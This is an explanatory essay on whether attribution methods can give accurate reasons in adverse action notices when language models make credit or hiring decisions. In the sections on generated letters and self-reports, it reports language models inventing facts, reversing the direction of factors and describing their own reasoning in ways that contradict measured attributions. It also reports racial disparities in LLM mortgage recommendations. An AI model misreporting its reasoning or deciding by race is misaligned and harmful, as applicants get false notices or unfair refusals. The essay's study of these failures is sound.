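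Grouping scores into reasons is easier with conventional models. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) explained credit models that stored home ownership as four columns, for mortgage, own, rent and other. They added the four scores together before ranking. The grouping was obvious because all four columns came from one variable, but sentences in a bank statement or an applicant's letter aren't labelled by variable.

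Adding token scores can also raise a fact's total just because the file repeats it. Suppose the file of the three-fact applicant from the previous section mentions her late payment twice. Each mention and her short employment then have a Shapley value of 1.33, so the late payment gets 2.67 in total. If the lender treats both mentions as one input, each fact gets 2 again, which is fairer because either fact alone would have had the full effect.

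Adding scores with opposite signs causes a different error. If twenty years in the same trade scores −0.5 and a new job scores +0.6, "employment" as a whole scores only +0.1, and the new job disappears from the ranking even though it counted heavily against the applicant.

It is therefore safer to define the factors first and then measure the effect of changing every mention of a factor at once, although finding every mention is difficult.

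Some inputs already combine several facts. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, trained a combination of five models on a dataset of 32,581 loan applications. A previous default ranked sixteenth of seventeen inputs by attribution, because an internal loan grade, which ranked second, already reflected the applicant's credit history. A notice that named the grade would accurately describe the model's input but omit the default, and it would probably be too vague under Regulation B. The same could happen if a lender pastes an internal grade into the file its language model reads, so the lender would have to trace the grade back to the facts that produced it.

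### The two baselines in Regulation B

The CFPB's comment 9(b)(2)-5 describes two ways of selecting reasons from a credit score. Both pick the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average for that factor. One method uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark.

The two methods can give the same person different reasons. Take an applicant with 20 points for credit history and 15 for income:

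| | Credit history | Income | First reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 20 | 15 | |
| Average of all applicants | 40 | 30 | |
| Shortfall | 20 | 15 | Credit history |
| Average of just-approved applicants | 32 | 31 | |
| Shortfall | 12 | 16 | Income |

Her points and the scoring system are the same in both cases. Only the comparison has changed, so the choice between the methods is a choice of baseline. When a system simply adds up points, the effect of a factor does not depend on the others, and its attribution is:

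score of factor i = average points on factor i − applicant's points on factor i

A positive score here counts towards refusal. Leave-one-out with replacement, integrated gradients and Shapley values would all give the shortfalls in the table if they used the same averages as their baseline. One of the sample notices states this comparison, telling applicants why they did not score well "compared with other applicants".

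A blank text matches neither of the official baselines, because it does not compare the applicant with anyone. A lender using a language model could get closer by borrowing facts from other files. To score employment, it would take the employment details of, say, 50 just-approved applicants, insert each set in turn into the refused application, and run the model:

score of factor i = s(x) − average over r of s(x with factor i taken from applicant r)

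Here x is the refused application, s is the decision score and r is one of the 50 applicants. The just-approved applicants are those whose decision scores were at or slightly below zero. For the other official baseline, the lender would draw the 50 from all applicants. Ten factors would take 501 runs, 50 for each factor and one on the original application.

Some of the resulting files would be odd, such as one for a 24-year-old with 20 years in the same job. Like leave-one-out, swapping one factor at a time can also miss overlapping facts. Shapley values over whole factors would avoid this problem but would require more runs.

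### Does the law already permit attribution?

Lenders have a good argument that if they choose a sensible baseline and apply it consistently, their reasons are not false just because another baseline would have produced a different list. Comment 9(b)(2)-5 does not require any one method, and it approves two that can give different main reasons for the same applicant. The rule therefore can't depend on every refusal having a single correct ranking of reasons.

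The comment also allows any other method that produces results "substantially similar" to either official method's. On a points system, attribution with the same baseline gives identical results. Shapley values are a natural extension to models that don't add up points, since they also divide the whole difference between the applicant and the baseline among the factors. Regulators have not treated unfamiliar data as a barrier either. Consumer Compliance Outlook notes that the banking agencies took the view in 2019 that lenders can generally explain decisions based on cash flow in a bank account.

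The similarity test is the weak point because both official methods start from the applicant's points on each factor. A language model produces no such points, so there is nothing to compare its attributions with. The lender could test its attribution software on an ordinary scorecard, where it can calculate the shortfalls directly. That would catch programming errors but would not show that the software explains the language model correctly.

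The disagreement between the two official methods is also harmless, because they use the same correct points and differ only in what they compare those points with. Two attribution methods, however, may disagree because one of them misrepresents how the model reached its decision. The comment gives lenders latitude in choosing the comparison, but they must still describe the factors accurately and include every principal reason.

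Another, narrower objection is that the comment covers credit scoring systems, while a lender's chatbot may count as a judgmental system. The better reading is that a lender may use attribution to select reasons, provided it can separately show that the scores reflect what the model relied on.

### The assumptions behind principal reasons

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that neither official method compares the applicant with the decision boundary, where a refusal would become an approval. The methods identify her greatest weaknesses, which may not be the ones she could most easily fix. Barocas and colleagues also doubt whether lenders use these methods.

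They identify four assumptions that make a short list of factors look more useful than it may be:

1. **A factor corresponds to something the applicant can do.** Someone refused because of her income might find a better-paid job, but this would reset her length of employment and could lead to another refusal.
2. **The lender's data put different factors on a common scale.** One lender's data might equate a year in a job with $5,000 of income, and another's with $10,000.
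3. **The factor matters only for this decision.** An applicant told that her employment is too short might turn down a job with better health insurance in order to get a loan later.
4. **The model is stable, consistent in direction and limited to yes or no.** A model might favour people with two to four years in their job over people with five or more. The reason "length of employment" would not then tell an applicant whether hers was too short or too long.

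The first and third assumptions affect how useful a reason is more than whether it is true. A notice can accurately name a factor that the applicant can't change, and it must name that factor if the lender relied on it.

Attribution partly solves the problem of scale, because it measures every factor by its effect on the decision score. But the baseline still depends on the lender's applicants. Two lenders with the same model and the same refused applicant could give different reasons because one usually serves richer people.

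The fourth assumption is particularly doubtful for language models, which aren't guaranteed to treat more income or longer employment as a point in the applicant's favor. A provider may also update the model between two applications. Worse loan terms can require reasons too, but a score that compares "deny" with "approve" can't explain why a lender offered a higher interest rate.

Barocas and colleagues are more broadly concerned that partial disclosure gives power to the lender. A lender that wanted to keep an awkward factor out of a notice could try different groupings and baselines until the factor fell out of the top four, and each choice might look reasonable on its own. Lenders can guard against this by fixing the factors, baseline and ranking rule in advance and keeping a dated record of them.

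### Ranking and cutting the list

A lender must rank factors by how strongly they pushed towards refusal. Many researchers instead rank them by the size of their scores regardless of sign, which can fill the list with facts in the applicant's favour. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, selected the three largest SHAP values for each of 100 students whom a model predicted would fail. For 33% of the students, all three values pushed towards passing, so the list contained no reason for the predicted failure.

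Stopping at four factors can also leave out much of the attribution. In Pratama and Tseng's loan data, an applicant's four largest attributions made up 72.3% of the total absolute attribution on average. For the median applicant, reaching 80% took six factors. In the invented file above, the rented home ranked fifth with a score of 0.25, not far below the loan size at 0.35. Four is not a legal limit, so the lender would still have to decide whether the fifth factor was a principal reason.

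Disagreements between methods also matter more when the list is short. Pratama and Tseng found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features across the loan data, but only one of their top three. LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP. Pratama and Tseng had averaged the two sets of scores, hoping for a more robust ranking, but concluded that averaging makes little sense when the methods rank the features differently.

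### Letting a language model write the letter

The final step is to put the reasons into words, and lenders may want to have a language model write a clear explanation from the ranked factors. Several studies have tested this using attributions from conventional models with named inputs. They measure whether the text matches the attributions, not whether the attributions are correct.

Language models can easily copy a ranked list of factors. Geng and colleagues gave three language models the ranked factors for 500 loans from each of two credit models and asked for the same ranking back. All but one of the 3,000 outputs were perfect. The exception changed delinquencies in the "past 2 years" to the "past 2 months", a small error that would make a reason in a notice false.

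The models did much worse when Geng and colleagues withheld the ranking and asked them to infer the four most important factors from the loan details and the predicted risk. On average, 6% to 52% of the models' choices matched the reference list, depending on the model and the prompt. Choosing four of the 24 factors at random would match about 17%. A lender therefore can't rely on a language model to infer the reasons for another model's prediction without attribution.

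Errors become more common when language models write prose. Van den Bulck and colleagues used 100 unfavourable predictions from each of four datasets, which covered loans, employment, school performance and law-school admission. Five language models wrote explanations from each person's details and the top three SHAP values, with their directions. Another model extracted the claims from each explanation, and software compared them with the original data. The researchers checked 100 of these extractions by hand and found 94 entirely correct.

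This table shows the percentage of claims that were correct. The last column covers only the loan applications:

| Model | Values | Direction | Order | Direction, loans only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 | 98.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 | 92.7 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 | 60.5 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 | 67.8 |

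Direction errors are the most serious for a notice. Presenting a point in the applicant's favour as a reason for refusal makes the notice false, and 86% of the direction errors did this. Swapping the first and second reasons does little harm, because Regulation B does not require creditors to list reasons in order of importance.

Van den Bulck and colleagues call such errors "plausible falsehoods". In the loan data, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour, as did a credit history labelled "critical". Both sound bad, and GPT-4o mini never described them correctly. The language models' explanations apparently reflected prior assumptions about credit instead of the scores provided.

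Some of the text was made up. When none of the supplied factors explained a prediction of failure, two models cited past difficulties in the records of students who had never failed a class. GPT-4o mini wrote that employees with outside job offers had received few. Errors also affected some groups more than others. In the employment data, GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important factor right for 70% of men but only 37% of women, because more of the women had a length of experience that it consistently misinterpreted.

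The models in this study are no longer the strongest available, and the better ones made far fewer mistakes. Newer models may well improve on them. But even low error rates add up, because one false claim is enough to spoil a letter. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, started with 100 explanations by a DeepSeek model, each covering four factors. The texts got 99% of values, 96% of directions and 90% of ranks right, yet 31 of the 100 contained at least one error. (He and Martens deliberately used the worst of four runs, to leave room for improvement.)

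They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 extract the claims, used a simple program to compare these with the SHAP values, and returned any errors to the language model for correction. By this check, two rounds of revision reduced faulty explanations from 30 to 3. Adding another agent to improve the flow of the text made the order of the factors less accurate on four of the five datasets, a risk not worth taking for smoother prose in a legal notice.

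Pratama and Tseng examined a single failure in detail. The applicant earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount, and the credit model put the probability of default at 94%. Phi-2, a small language model, cited the applicant's age, income and plan to use the money for a business venture as reasons for the high risk. The attributions showed that all three had lowered the predicted risk. The explanation did not mention the loan amount, which had by far the largest effect. One case can't establish an error rate, but it shows that instructions can fail even when the prompt gives the correct direction of each factor it supplies.

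They propose three automatic checks:

- Every factor in the text was in the list supplied to the language model.
- The text gives the correct direction for each factor.
- The text mentions the most important factor.

Any of these checks would have caught the faulty explanation. If a text fails a check, the system can use a fixed template instead. For a legal notice, the third check should cover every principal reason, because leaving out the second most important one can also break the law.

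The model that makes a decision may be no better at explaining it. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) used language models as financial classifiers and computed SHAP values for their decisions. The models' reports of the direction in which important factors influenced those decisions often contradicted these values. Asking one of the models, Gemma 2 9B, for its reasoning raised agreement only from 50.0% to 57.2%. The study attributes the mismatch to associations with the factors' names. The loan explanations contained similar plausible falsehoods.

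Instead of generating prose, a lender can often use software to match each factor to a phrase that a person has approved, because a notice need not explain how a factor affected the decision. This prevents a language model from inventing facts in the notice, but the lender has to add new phrases when its model relies on something unusual.

### How one vendor does it

Upstart, a company that uses AI to assess borrowers, describes a similar process in *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices*, an undated article from before the end of 2024. The article is a vendor's account of its own practice and gives no error rates. Upstart's models use named variables, so the company does not have to find factors in free text.

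The company computes SHAP values for each refused applicant, adds them up within predefined groups of similar variables, and ranks the groups by how much they counted against the applicant. For example, a "recent inquiries" group would include the number of credit inquiries in the past six months and the number of days with inquiries in the past month.

Upstart also uses a "directionality score" to check whether a statement such as "balances too high" matches the applicant's data, and the system chooses a different statement if it doesn't. The check is needed because high balances usually count against an applicant, but Upstart's models may sometimes treat low balances as the risk. The applicant therefore learns which way the factor counted, which addresses one of Barocas and colleagues' concerns.

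The article describes plans to group variables with similar meanings and have a language model draft a message for each group. A person would review and refine each message before the company used it. Reusing reviewed messages is much safer than generating a new letter for every applicant, because one careful review can cover thousands of notices. Grouping by meaning is less reassuring, because two variables can seem similar and still be distinct factors in the model.

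Upstart has separate wording for missing data. If an applicant did not provide her savings and this counted against her, the notice gives the reason as "lack of information regarding current savings and investments", which describes what the model used more accurately than implying that her savings were too low. But this wording may conflict with CFPB's rule against citing missing information when the lender had enough data to decide. Upstart could reply that its model scored the absence as a factor, and the sample forms do include "no credit file" as a reason. A language model could also treat the absence of a fact as a factor, but the application would contain no token for that absence that attribution could score.

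## Do the highest-scoring tokens name the factors the model used?

Token attribution does better than chance at finding what a language model relied on, but it also makes mistakes that a lender can't see from the scores. Careful grouping and wording can't correct a score that misrepresents the model, so the lender has to measure faithfulness. This is difficult because the lender has no list of the model's true reasons to compare the scores with.

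*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives a testable definition of faithfulness. Scores are faithful if they predict, within a specified tolerance, how the output responds to a specified kind of change to the input. The changes must also be valid, which for masked text means that the model saw masked text in training. By this standard, gradient methods fail because they measure much smaller changes than people care about, and perturbation methods fail because they produce text unlike the training data.

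A score can therefore be faithful for one purpose but not another. For example, a score that correctly predicts the effect of deleting "4 months" may poorly predict the effect of replacing it with "4 years".

### Deleting the highest-scoring tokens

The most common test removes the highest-scoring tokens and measures how much the decision changes. If those tokens drove a refusal, removing them should make "deny" much less likely. A second test keeps only the highest-scoring tokens, which should be enough to preserve the decision. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) runs both tests on six language models, replacing the embeddings of removed tokens with zeros.

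A lender could run these tests on any application without knowing the true reasons for the refusal, but the results can mislead. The tests change the text in much the same way that perturbation methods do to compute their scores, so they partly check those methods against themselves. The decision may also change because the remaining text no longer reads normally, even if the model did not rely on the missing facts.

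A correct attribution can fail a deletion test when facts overlap. The invented applicant from earlier has a late payment, short employment and a large loan, with a decision score of 2.5. Either of the first two facts is enough for a refusal, so deleting only the late payment leaves the score at 2.5. Deleting only the loan lowers it to 2. After one deletion, an attribution that ranks the loan first therefore looks better than one that ranks the late payment first, even though it is worse. The test ranks the two correctly only after both the late payment and the short employment have been deleted.

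A model can also compensate for deleted text. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found that deletions had a limited effect on generated biographies, because models can produce plausible text from memory. Similarly, a model reading a loan file might infer a deleted salary from the applicant's job title, which would make the salary seem unimportant.

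Some recent methods do well on deletion tests. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) presents a method that traces influence through a model's written reasoning instead of scoring the input directly. It beat the direct approach in all 40 comparisons on two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, with an average gain of 11% overall and 16% on mathematics problems. This is good evidence that the new rankings are better than the old ones, but a lender can't tell from a relative gain how often the top-ranked factor is the right one.

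### Randomising the model's weights

Another test replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers and recomputes the attribution scores. The scores should change completely, since the model has lost everything it learned. If they stay much the same, they reflect the content of the application rather than how the model reached its decision. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this test in 2018 for image classifiers and found that some popular methods produced nearly the same picture for a trained network as for a random one.

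Passing is a minimum requirement, since the test can expose a method that ignores the model, but a method that passes may still rank the factors incorrectly. Leave-one-out should pass almost automatically, because it is computed from the model's outputs, and a random model produces different outputs. Yet it gave the invented applicant's late payment a score of zero.

### Planting a known rule

The most direct test is to give a model a rule and check whether attribution finds it. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, did this with five open models that return a probability for each permitted answer, much like a lender's "approve" and "deny". In 86 test cases, the models read routine medical notes with an instruction to treat a note as an emergency if it contained certain code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt". Depending on the case, the rule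 required one specific word, any one of two or three words, or two words together.

In 28 cases, any one of several words was enough, as with the invented applicant's late payment and short employment. Delaunay computed Shapley scores for pairs of words, which can show that two words overlap. Scores based on log-odds recovered the rule in 89% to 100% of these cases, while scores based on probabilities recovered it in 57% to 82%.

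Attributions computed on probabilities do worse because probabilities change little near 0 and 1. In one of Delaunay's illustrations, removing a warning sign lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, a large change, but lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. A lender should therefore compute attributions on the logarithmic decision score rather than on the probability of "deny".

A planted rule can be used to check an attribution only if the model follows the rule. The smallest of the five models followed it in 33.7% of its trials. In the other trials, an attribution that gave the code words low scores may have been correct.

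Delaunay also wrote synthetic emergency-room notes containing one or two sentences that should determine how urgent the case was. A third of the notes had an alarming but irrelevant sentence, such as one about a worried family. The next table shows results for the smallest model. The middle column shows how much the probability of the model's answer fell, on average, when between 1% and 50% of the words were deleted, highest scores first. The last column shows the share of top-scoring words that came from the decisive sentences.

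| Method | Fall in probability | Top words in decisive sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.433 | 55–56% |
| LIME | 0.464 | 50–52% |
| Shapley values, on probabilities | 0.453 | 48–49% |
| Shapley values, on log-odds | 0.446 | 48–49% |
| Random order | 0.056 | 33–34% |

All the methods clearly beat a random order. They were also fairly good at avoiding the distracting, alarming sentences, which supplied 12% to 19% of the top words, compared with about 25% in a random order. But the best method differed between the two tests. Leave-one-out came last of the four in the deletion test and first at finding the decisive sentences. A lender that chose its method using only a deletion test would have rejected the one that found those sentences most reliably.

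It would be too harsh to read 55% as an error rate of 45%. The decisive sentences contain words like "is" and "with", which a good attribution should score near zero. This model also classified only 64% of the notes correctly, so even when it was right it may have relied on other words. (Delaunay counted only the notes it got right.)

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a known-answer test on a model's internal features, which are patterns of activity inside the model. The test used 100 pairs of texts that differed by one edit and measured whether SHAP ranked the features affected by the edit above others. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. SHAP scored 0.79 when the edit inserted words but only 0.52 when it removed them. The low score for removals is a bad sign for explaining refusals that depend on something missing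 from the file, although the result does not carry over directly to tokens.

Models that reason at length are even harder to explain with token attribution. In Pan and colleagues' tests, attribution missed more of the key tokens as the reasoning grew longer.

### When Shapley values and integrated gradients amount to guessing

Better software can't remove every attribution error. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that Shapley values and integrated gradients can do no better than random guessing on some questions.

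The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference from the baseline. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate effects, each input gets the score it would get on its own.

Suppose a model's only input is months in the current job, and higher scores make refusal more likely. The baseline is someone with 60 months and a score of −1, while the applicant has 4 months and a score of 1. Completeness requires the attribution for employment to be +2, the difference between the two scores, whatever the model does between 4 and 60 months. The score might fall steadily over that range, so that staying in the job longer helps at once. Or it might rise until month 12 and only then fall, so that six more months would make refusal more likely. The attribution is +2 in both cases, so nobody can tell from it which one applies to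 the applicant.

Bilodeau and colleagues generalised this into a result about tests. Imagine using attribution scores to choose between two descriptions of the model near the applicant, such as "more months would lower the score" and "more months would raise it". Let specificity be the chance of correctly accepting the first description, for whichever model makes that chance lowest. Let sensitivity be the same for the second description. The theorem states that

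specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the scores and flips a coin gets 0.5 for each, which already reaches this limit. The theorem has four main conditions:

1. The attribution method is complete and linear, as Shapley values and integrated gradients are. Plain gradients and LIME are not covered.
2. The possible models are varied enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with simple, piecewise straight behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are.
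3. At least part of the baseline lies outside the range of values around the applicant that the question concerns.
4. The input can take more than a few values. Months in a job can, but a token that is only present or absent cannot.

There are exceptions. Every standard method recovers the behaviour of a linear model. The plain gradient correctly answers questions that concern only extremely small changes to the input, although Shapley values and integrated gradients may not.

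The theorem concerns the worst case over all possible models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on trained models. They trained ten small neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They tested whether attribution could show which inputs the output was sensitive to, and whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output. Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, gradients and LIME sometimes did much better. None of these networks was a language model, but it would be optimistic to expect attribution to work better on language models, which are far larger.

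The most important reply for lenders is that Regulation B's two official methods compare the applicant with an average, and neither measures what a small change would do. In the one-input example, +2 correctly measures how much her employment counted against her relative to the baseline. So the theorem does not show that "length of employment" is a false reason, but it does undermine any advice the lender adds, such as "try again in six months", and the counterfactual explanations that the EU's Court of Justice suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

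It also undermines the way lenders shorten a list of factors. Bilodeau and colleagues stress that a score of zero does not imply that the model ignores an input, yet a lender that leaves out a factor because of its low score assumes that the model largely ignores it.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single inputs can fail even on very simple models if just one group of inputs is correlated, whereas the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues relies on more complicated models. It also proves that scores for groups of inputs can succeed where single scores fail. This supports measuring whole factors, such as all the employment information in the file, instead of adding up token scores afterwards.

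As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and querying the model directly. To find out whether a model was sensitive to any of ten inputs, they needed about 20,000 runs to catch over 90% of sensitive cases with no false alarms. That guarantee holds for every model whose output changes no faster than a set limit. A lender needs far fewer runs to check whether one particular change would have reversed one refusal.

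### Irrelevant facts with high Shapley scores

Huang and Marques-Silva criticize Shapley values on different grounds. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one set of features whose values guarantee the prediction whatever the other features are, and from which no feature can be dropped without losing that guarantee. Otherwise, the feature is irrelevant. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) describes the worst case, in which a relevant feature gets a score of zero while an irrelevant one gets a nonzero score. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones, for yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs. These results concern exact Shapley values, so more computation would not help.

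An invented lender with two facts is enough to produce the worst case:

| Applicant | Decision score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy, income verified | 1 | Refuse |
| Bankruptcy, income not verified | 1 | Refuse |
| No bankruptcy, income verified | −1 | Approve |
| No bankruptcy, income not verified | 7 | Refuse |

For example, an applicant has a bankruptcy and a verified income. The bankruptcy alone guarantees her refusal, and verifying her income did not change her score. The baseline is the average of all four rows, which is 2.

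If the bankruptcy comes first, the average score falls from 2 to 1, so the bankruptcy gets −1 and the verified income then gets 0. If the verified income comes first, the average score falls from 2 to 0, so the income gets −2, and the bankruptcy then raises the score to 1 and gets +1. Averaged over the two orders, the bankruptcy gets 0 and the verified income gets −1. The attribution therefore gives no weight to the bankruptcy, the only fact behind the refusal, and the lender has no reason to put in its notice.

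The average of all four rows is a poor baseline because it is itself a refusal. If the lender instead compares the applicant with the approved applicant in the third row, the bankruptcy scores +2 and the verified income scores 0, as they should. Regulation B's baseline of just-approved applicants would have the same effect here.

Huang and Marques-Silva's definition of relevance is also open to dispute. It classes features as relevant or irrelevant without ranking them, so if a refusal rested on thirty small weaknesses, most of them might count as relevant, and the lender would still have to choose the principal ones. The proofs show that a feature with a high Shapley score can be irrelevant, but not how often this happens in real credit models.

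### Explanation tools on conventional credit models

The largest test in lending, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), used conventional models and credit-bureau records from across the United States between 2009 and 2017. Stanford and FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, ran the study with funding from JPMorgan Chase and Mastercard's philanthropic centre, among others. The researchers built credit card models, selected 3,000 applicants with more than a 10% chance of default according to one of them, and treated these applicants as refused. Five companies' tools and four open-source versions then named four factors behind each refusal.

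The researchers did not know the true reasons either, so they designed two indirect tests. One test finds another applicant who closely matches the refused applicant on the four named factors. If those factors explain the refusal, the model should refuse the match too. The other test improves the four factors where possible and measures how many refused applicants the model would then approve. This table gives average results, with low figures better in the "matches" columns and high figures better in the "changes" columns:

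| Factors chosen by | Complex models: matches approved | Complex models: approved after changes | Simple model: matches approved | Simple model: approved after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, highest positive scores | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Random choice | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

SHAP did very well on complex models when the tools tracked which factors pushed towards refusal. Tools that ranked SHAP scores by size alone did worse, with up to 24% of matches approved. LIME was barely better than random choice on complex models, but it beat SHAP in one of the two tests on the simple model, a logistic regression. LIME's better result there is plausible because it fits a linear formula and a logistic regression is linear in log-odds.

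FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) concluded that some tools give reliable information, though none did best on every regulatory task. This is the best evidence for attribution in credit, and it weakens any claim that the impossibility theorems make Shapley values useless in practice.

However, a tool can pass the matching test and still name the wrong factor in a notice. If two inputs are closely correlated, applicants who match on one will tend to match on the other. Blattner and colleagues partly addressed this problem by also changing the input most closely correlated with each named factor. On every model tested, the factors selected using signed SHAP scores had a larger effect than their correlated inputs, but the researchers wrote that they could not confirm that the named factors were the most important.

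The study also could not test the final step, translating the inputs into reasons for a notice, because the data provider had hidden some of their names. Changing the factors that the best tool identified led to approval for only 32% of refused applicants on the simple model and 15% on the complex ones. The models used hundreds of inputs, so four factors rarely accounted for enough of the score to reverse the decision.

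### Language models that predict loan repayment

AlMarri and colleagues applied SHAP to three small open language models, using 250 LendingClub loans. The models predicted repayment moderately well, scoring between 0.61 and 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. LightGBM, a conventional machine-learning model, scored 0.73.

According to SHAP, LendingClub's own loan grade was the most important input for all three language models, while the finer sub-grade was the most important for LightGBM. Higher interest rates raised the predicted chance of repayment in LightGBM but lowered it in the language models. A lender using one of these language models therefore could not explain its decisions with reasons taken from a conventional model trained on the same loans.

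AlMarri and colleagues used SHAP to judge the models' own explanations and did not check SHAP itself, so their study does not test attribution. To limit computation, they also averaged over only four random orders of the 21 inputs. In Gemma 2 9B's explanation, a high ratio of debt to income was bad for repayment, but in the SHAP results high ratios counted in the applicant's favour. Either could be wrong. Raising the ratio in a few applications and running the model again would have helped to show which.

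*Accept or Deny?* (2025) applied token attribution to language models' loan decisions and found no input that the models consistently relied on. In its US data, the loan's identification number, a code such as "LP002101", strongly influenced most decisions.

If that attribution is faithful, the models were deciding people's loans partly by an arbitrary label, and an accurate notice would have to include that. If it isn't, a lender using it would send out absurd reasons. The lender can't tell which is true from the scores alone, but can find out by changing the number and rerunning the model. A lender should not discard a strange score just because no loan officer would have used that fact, since finding such faults is one of the main uses of attribution.

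None of these studies checked a language model's attributions against known reasons for real lending or hiring decisions. Blattner and colleagues used real credit records, but they tested conventional models on simulated refusals. Delaunay's tests had known correct answers but used code words and invented patients. In hiring, Roy and colleagues checked whether models' stated assessments were consistent with the CVs, and noted that this doesn't show whether an explanation reflects the model's internal computation. Much of the other testing is small or has little to do with lending. For instance, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* compares gradient and perturbation methods on six models but only seven prompts.

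### What error rate could a lender tolerate?

Benchmarks report averages, but Regulation B requires each notice to be accurate. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) distinguishes two errors a model can make when it names the information it relied on. It can leave out something that influenced the answer (an omission) or name something that didn't (a false attribution). A notice with a false attribution fails the accuracy test, and one with an omission fails the completeness test if the missing factor was a principal reason.

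Even a small error rate per factor makes many notices wrong. If a notice names four factors, each correct 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, only 81% of notices would be entirely correct, before counting any omissions. At 99% per factor, 96% would be, so a lender that refuses 100,000 people a year would send about 4,000 notices with at least one wrong factor. To get 99% of notices right, each factor would have to be correct 99.75% of the time. No test described above comes close to demonstrating that accuracy for a language model.

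Under section 1002.16(c) of Regulation B, a faulty notice is not a violation if it results from an inadvertent error. Section 1002.2(s) limits this to mechanical, electronic or clerical errors that were unintentional and happened despite procedures reasonably designed to avoid them. A bug that mixed up one batch of letters would probably qualify. A lender would have a much weaker case if it chose an attribution method knowing that one notice in twenty would be wrong, because those errors would come from the method working as designed.

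The regulation sets no acceptable rate for such errors, so on a strict reading it allows none. A regulator or court might accept some in practice, but the lender would still have to show its error rate. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its notices were wrong, it would have to check about 300 randomly chosen notices and find no errors. It could check only refusals whose true reasons it already knew. With a language model, those are mostly test cases the lender created itself, and a low error rate on them may not hold for real applicants.

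## Can attribution reveal reliance on a protected attribute?

Attribution can detect when a language model uses a protected attribute stated in the applicant's file. It is much less reliable when the model relies on a proxy for the attribute, and it can miss an attribute that shows only in how someone writes. One applicant's scores cannot reveal disparate impact, because that depends on how many people in each group a lender or employer rejects.

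### When the file states the attribute

Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Token attribution is well suited to finding faults like this, because the word would probably have scored strongly towards rejection on many CVs, and anyone reading the scores could have noticed the pattern.

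A high score on a word such as "Black" still needs checking, because the word may not refer to race. In "Six Sigma Black Belt", it is part of a quality management qualification. The law also permits some uses of protected attributes, such as a lender considering age to assess how long an applicant's income will last. A high score on "Age: 58" therefore shows that the line pushed the model towards refusal relative to the baseline, but not that the lender broke the law.

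Low scores are harder to interpret, partly because an attribute can decide a case without being a principal reason. For example, an invented CV might have a decision score of 0.04, just high enough for rejection. The line stating that the candidate is a woman contributes 0.06, less than any other factor. It would not appear in a list of principal reasons, but without it the score would be −0.02 and she would have advanced. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court said the usual test of causation under Title VII directs courts to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". Her sex meets that test, even though other factors contributed more.

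Repetition can also hide an attribute's influence. If the CV states the candidate's sex, her first name is Mary and a referee calls her "she", deleting any one of these leaves the other two. Leave-one-out may then score all three near zero, as it did with the invented borrower's late payment and short employment. The employer would have to change all three at once to test whether the candidate's sex affected the output.

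A low attribution score for race in one file also doesn't reveal much about other files. Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, took real US mortgage applications, assigned each a race and a credit score, and asked commercial language models for a recommendation. White applicants were 8.5% more likely to be approved than Black applicants with the same finances. The gap was wider at a low credit score of 640, where the approval rate was about 95% for white applicants and below 80% for Black applicants.

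Those models are now old, and the approval gap disappeared when the researchers told the model to make unbiased decisions. But the pattern still shows a limit of attribution. Race had the most effect on weak applications, so a near-zero score for race in a strong applicant's file could have been correct without revealing how the model treated weaker applicants.

### When a name, college or postcode carries it

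A hiring tool can favour men even if nobody designed it to. KEYT, a Californian television station, explains that a tool trained on the profiles of existing employees may favour candidates of the same race or sex as those employees. The journalist Hilke Schellmann has described a CV tool that gave more points for "baseball" than for "softball", which in the United States is mostly a women's sport.

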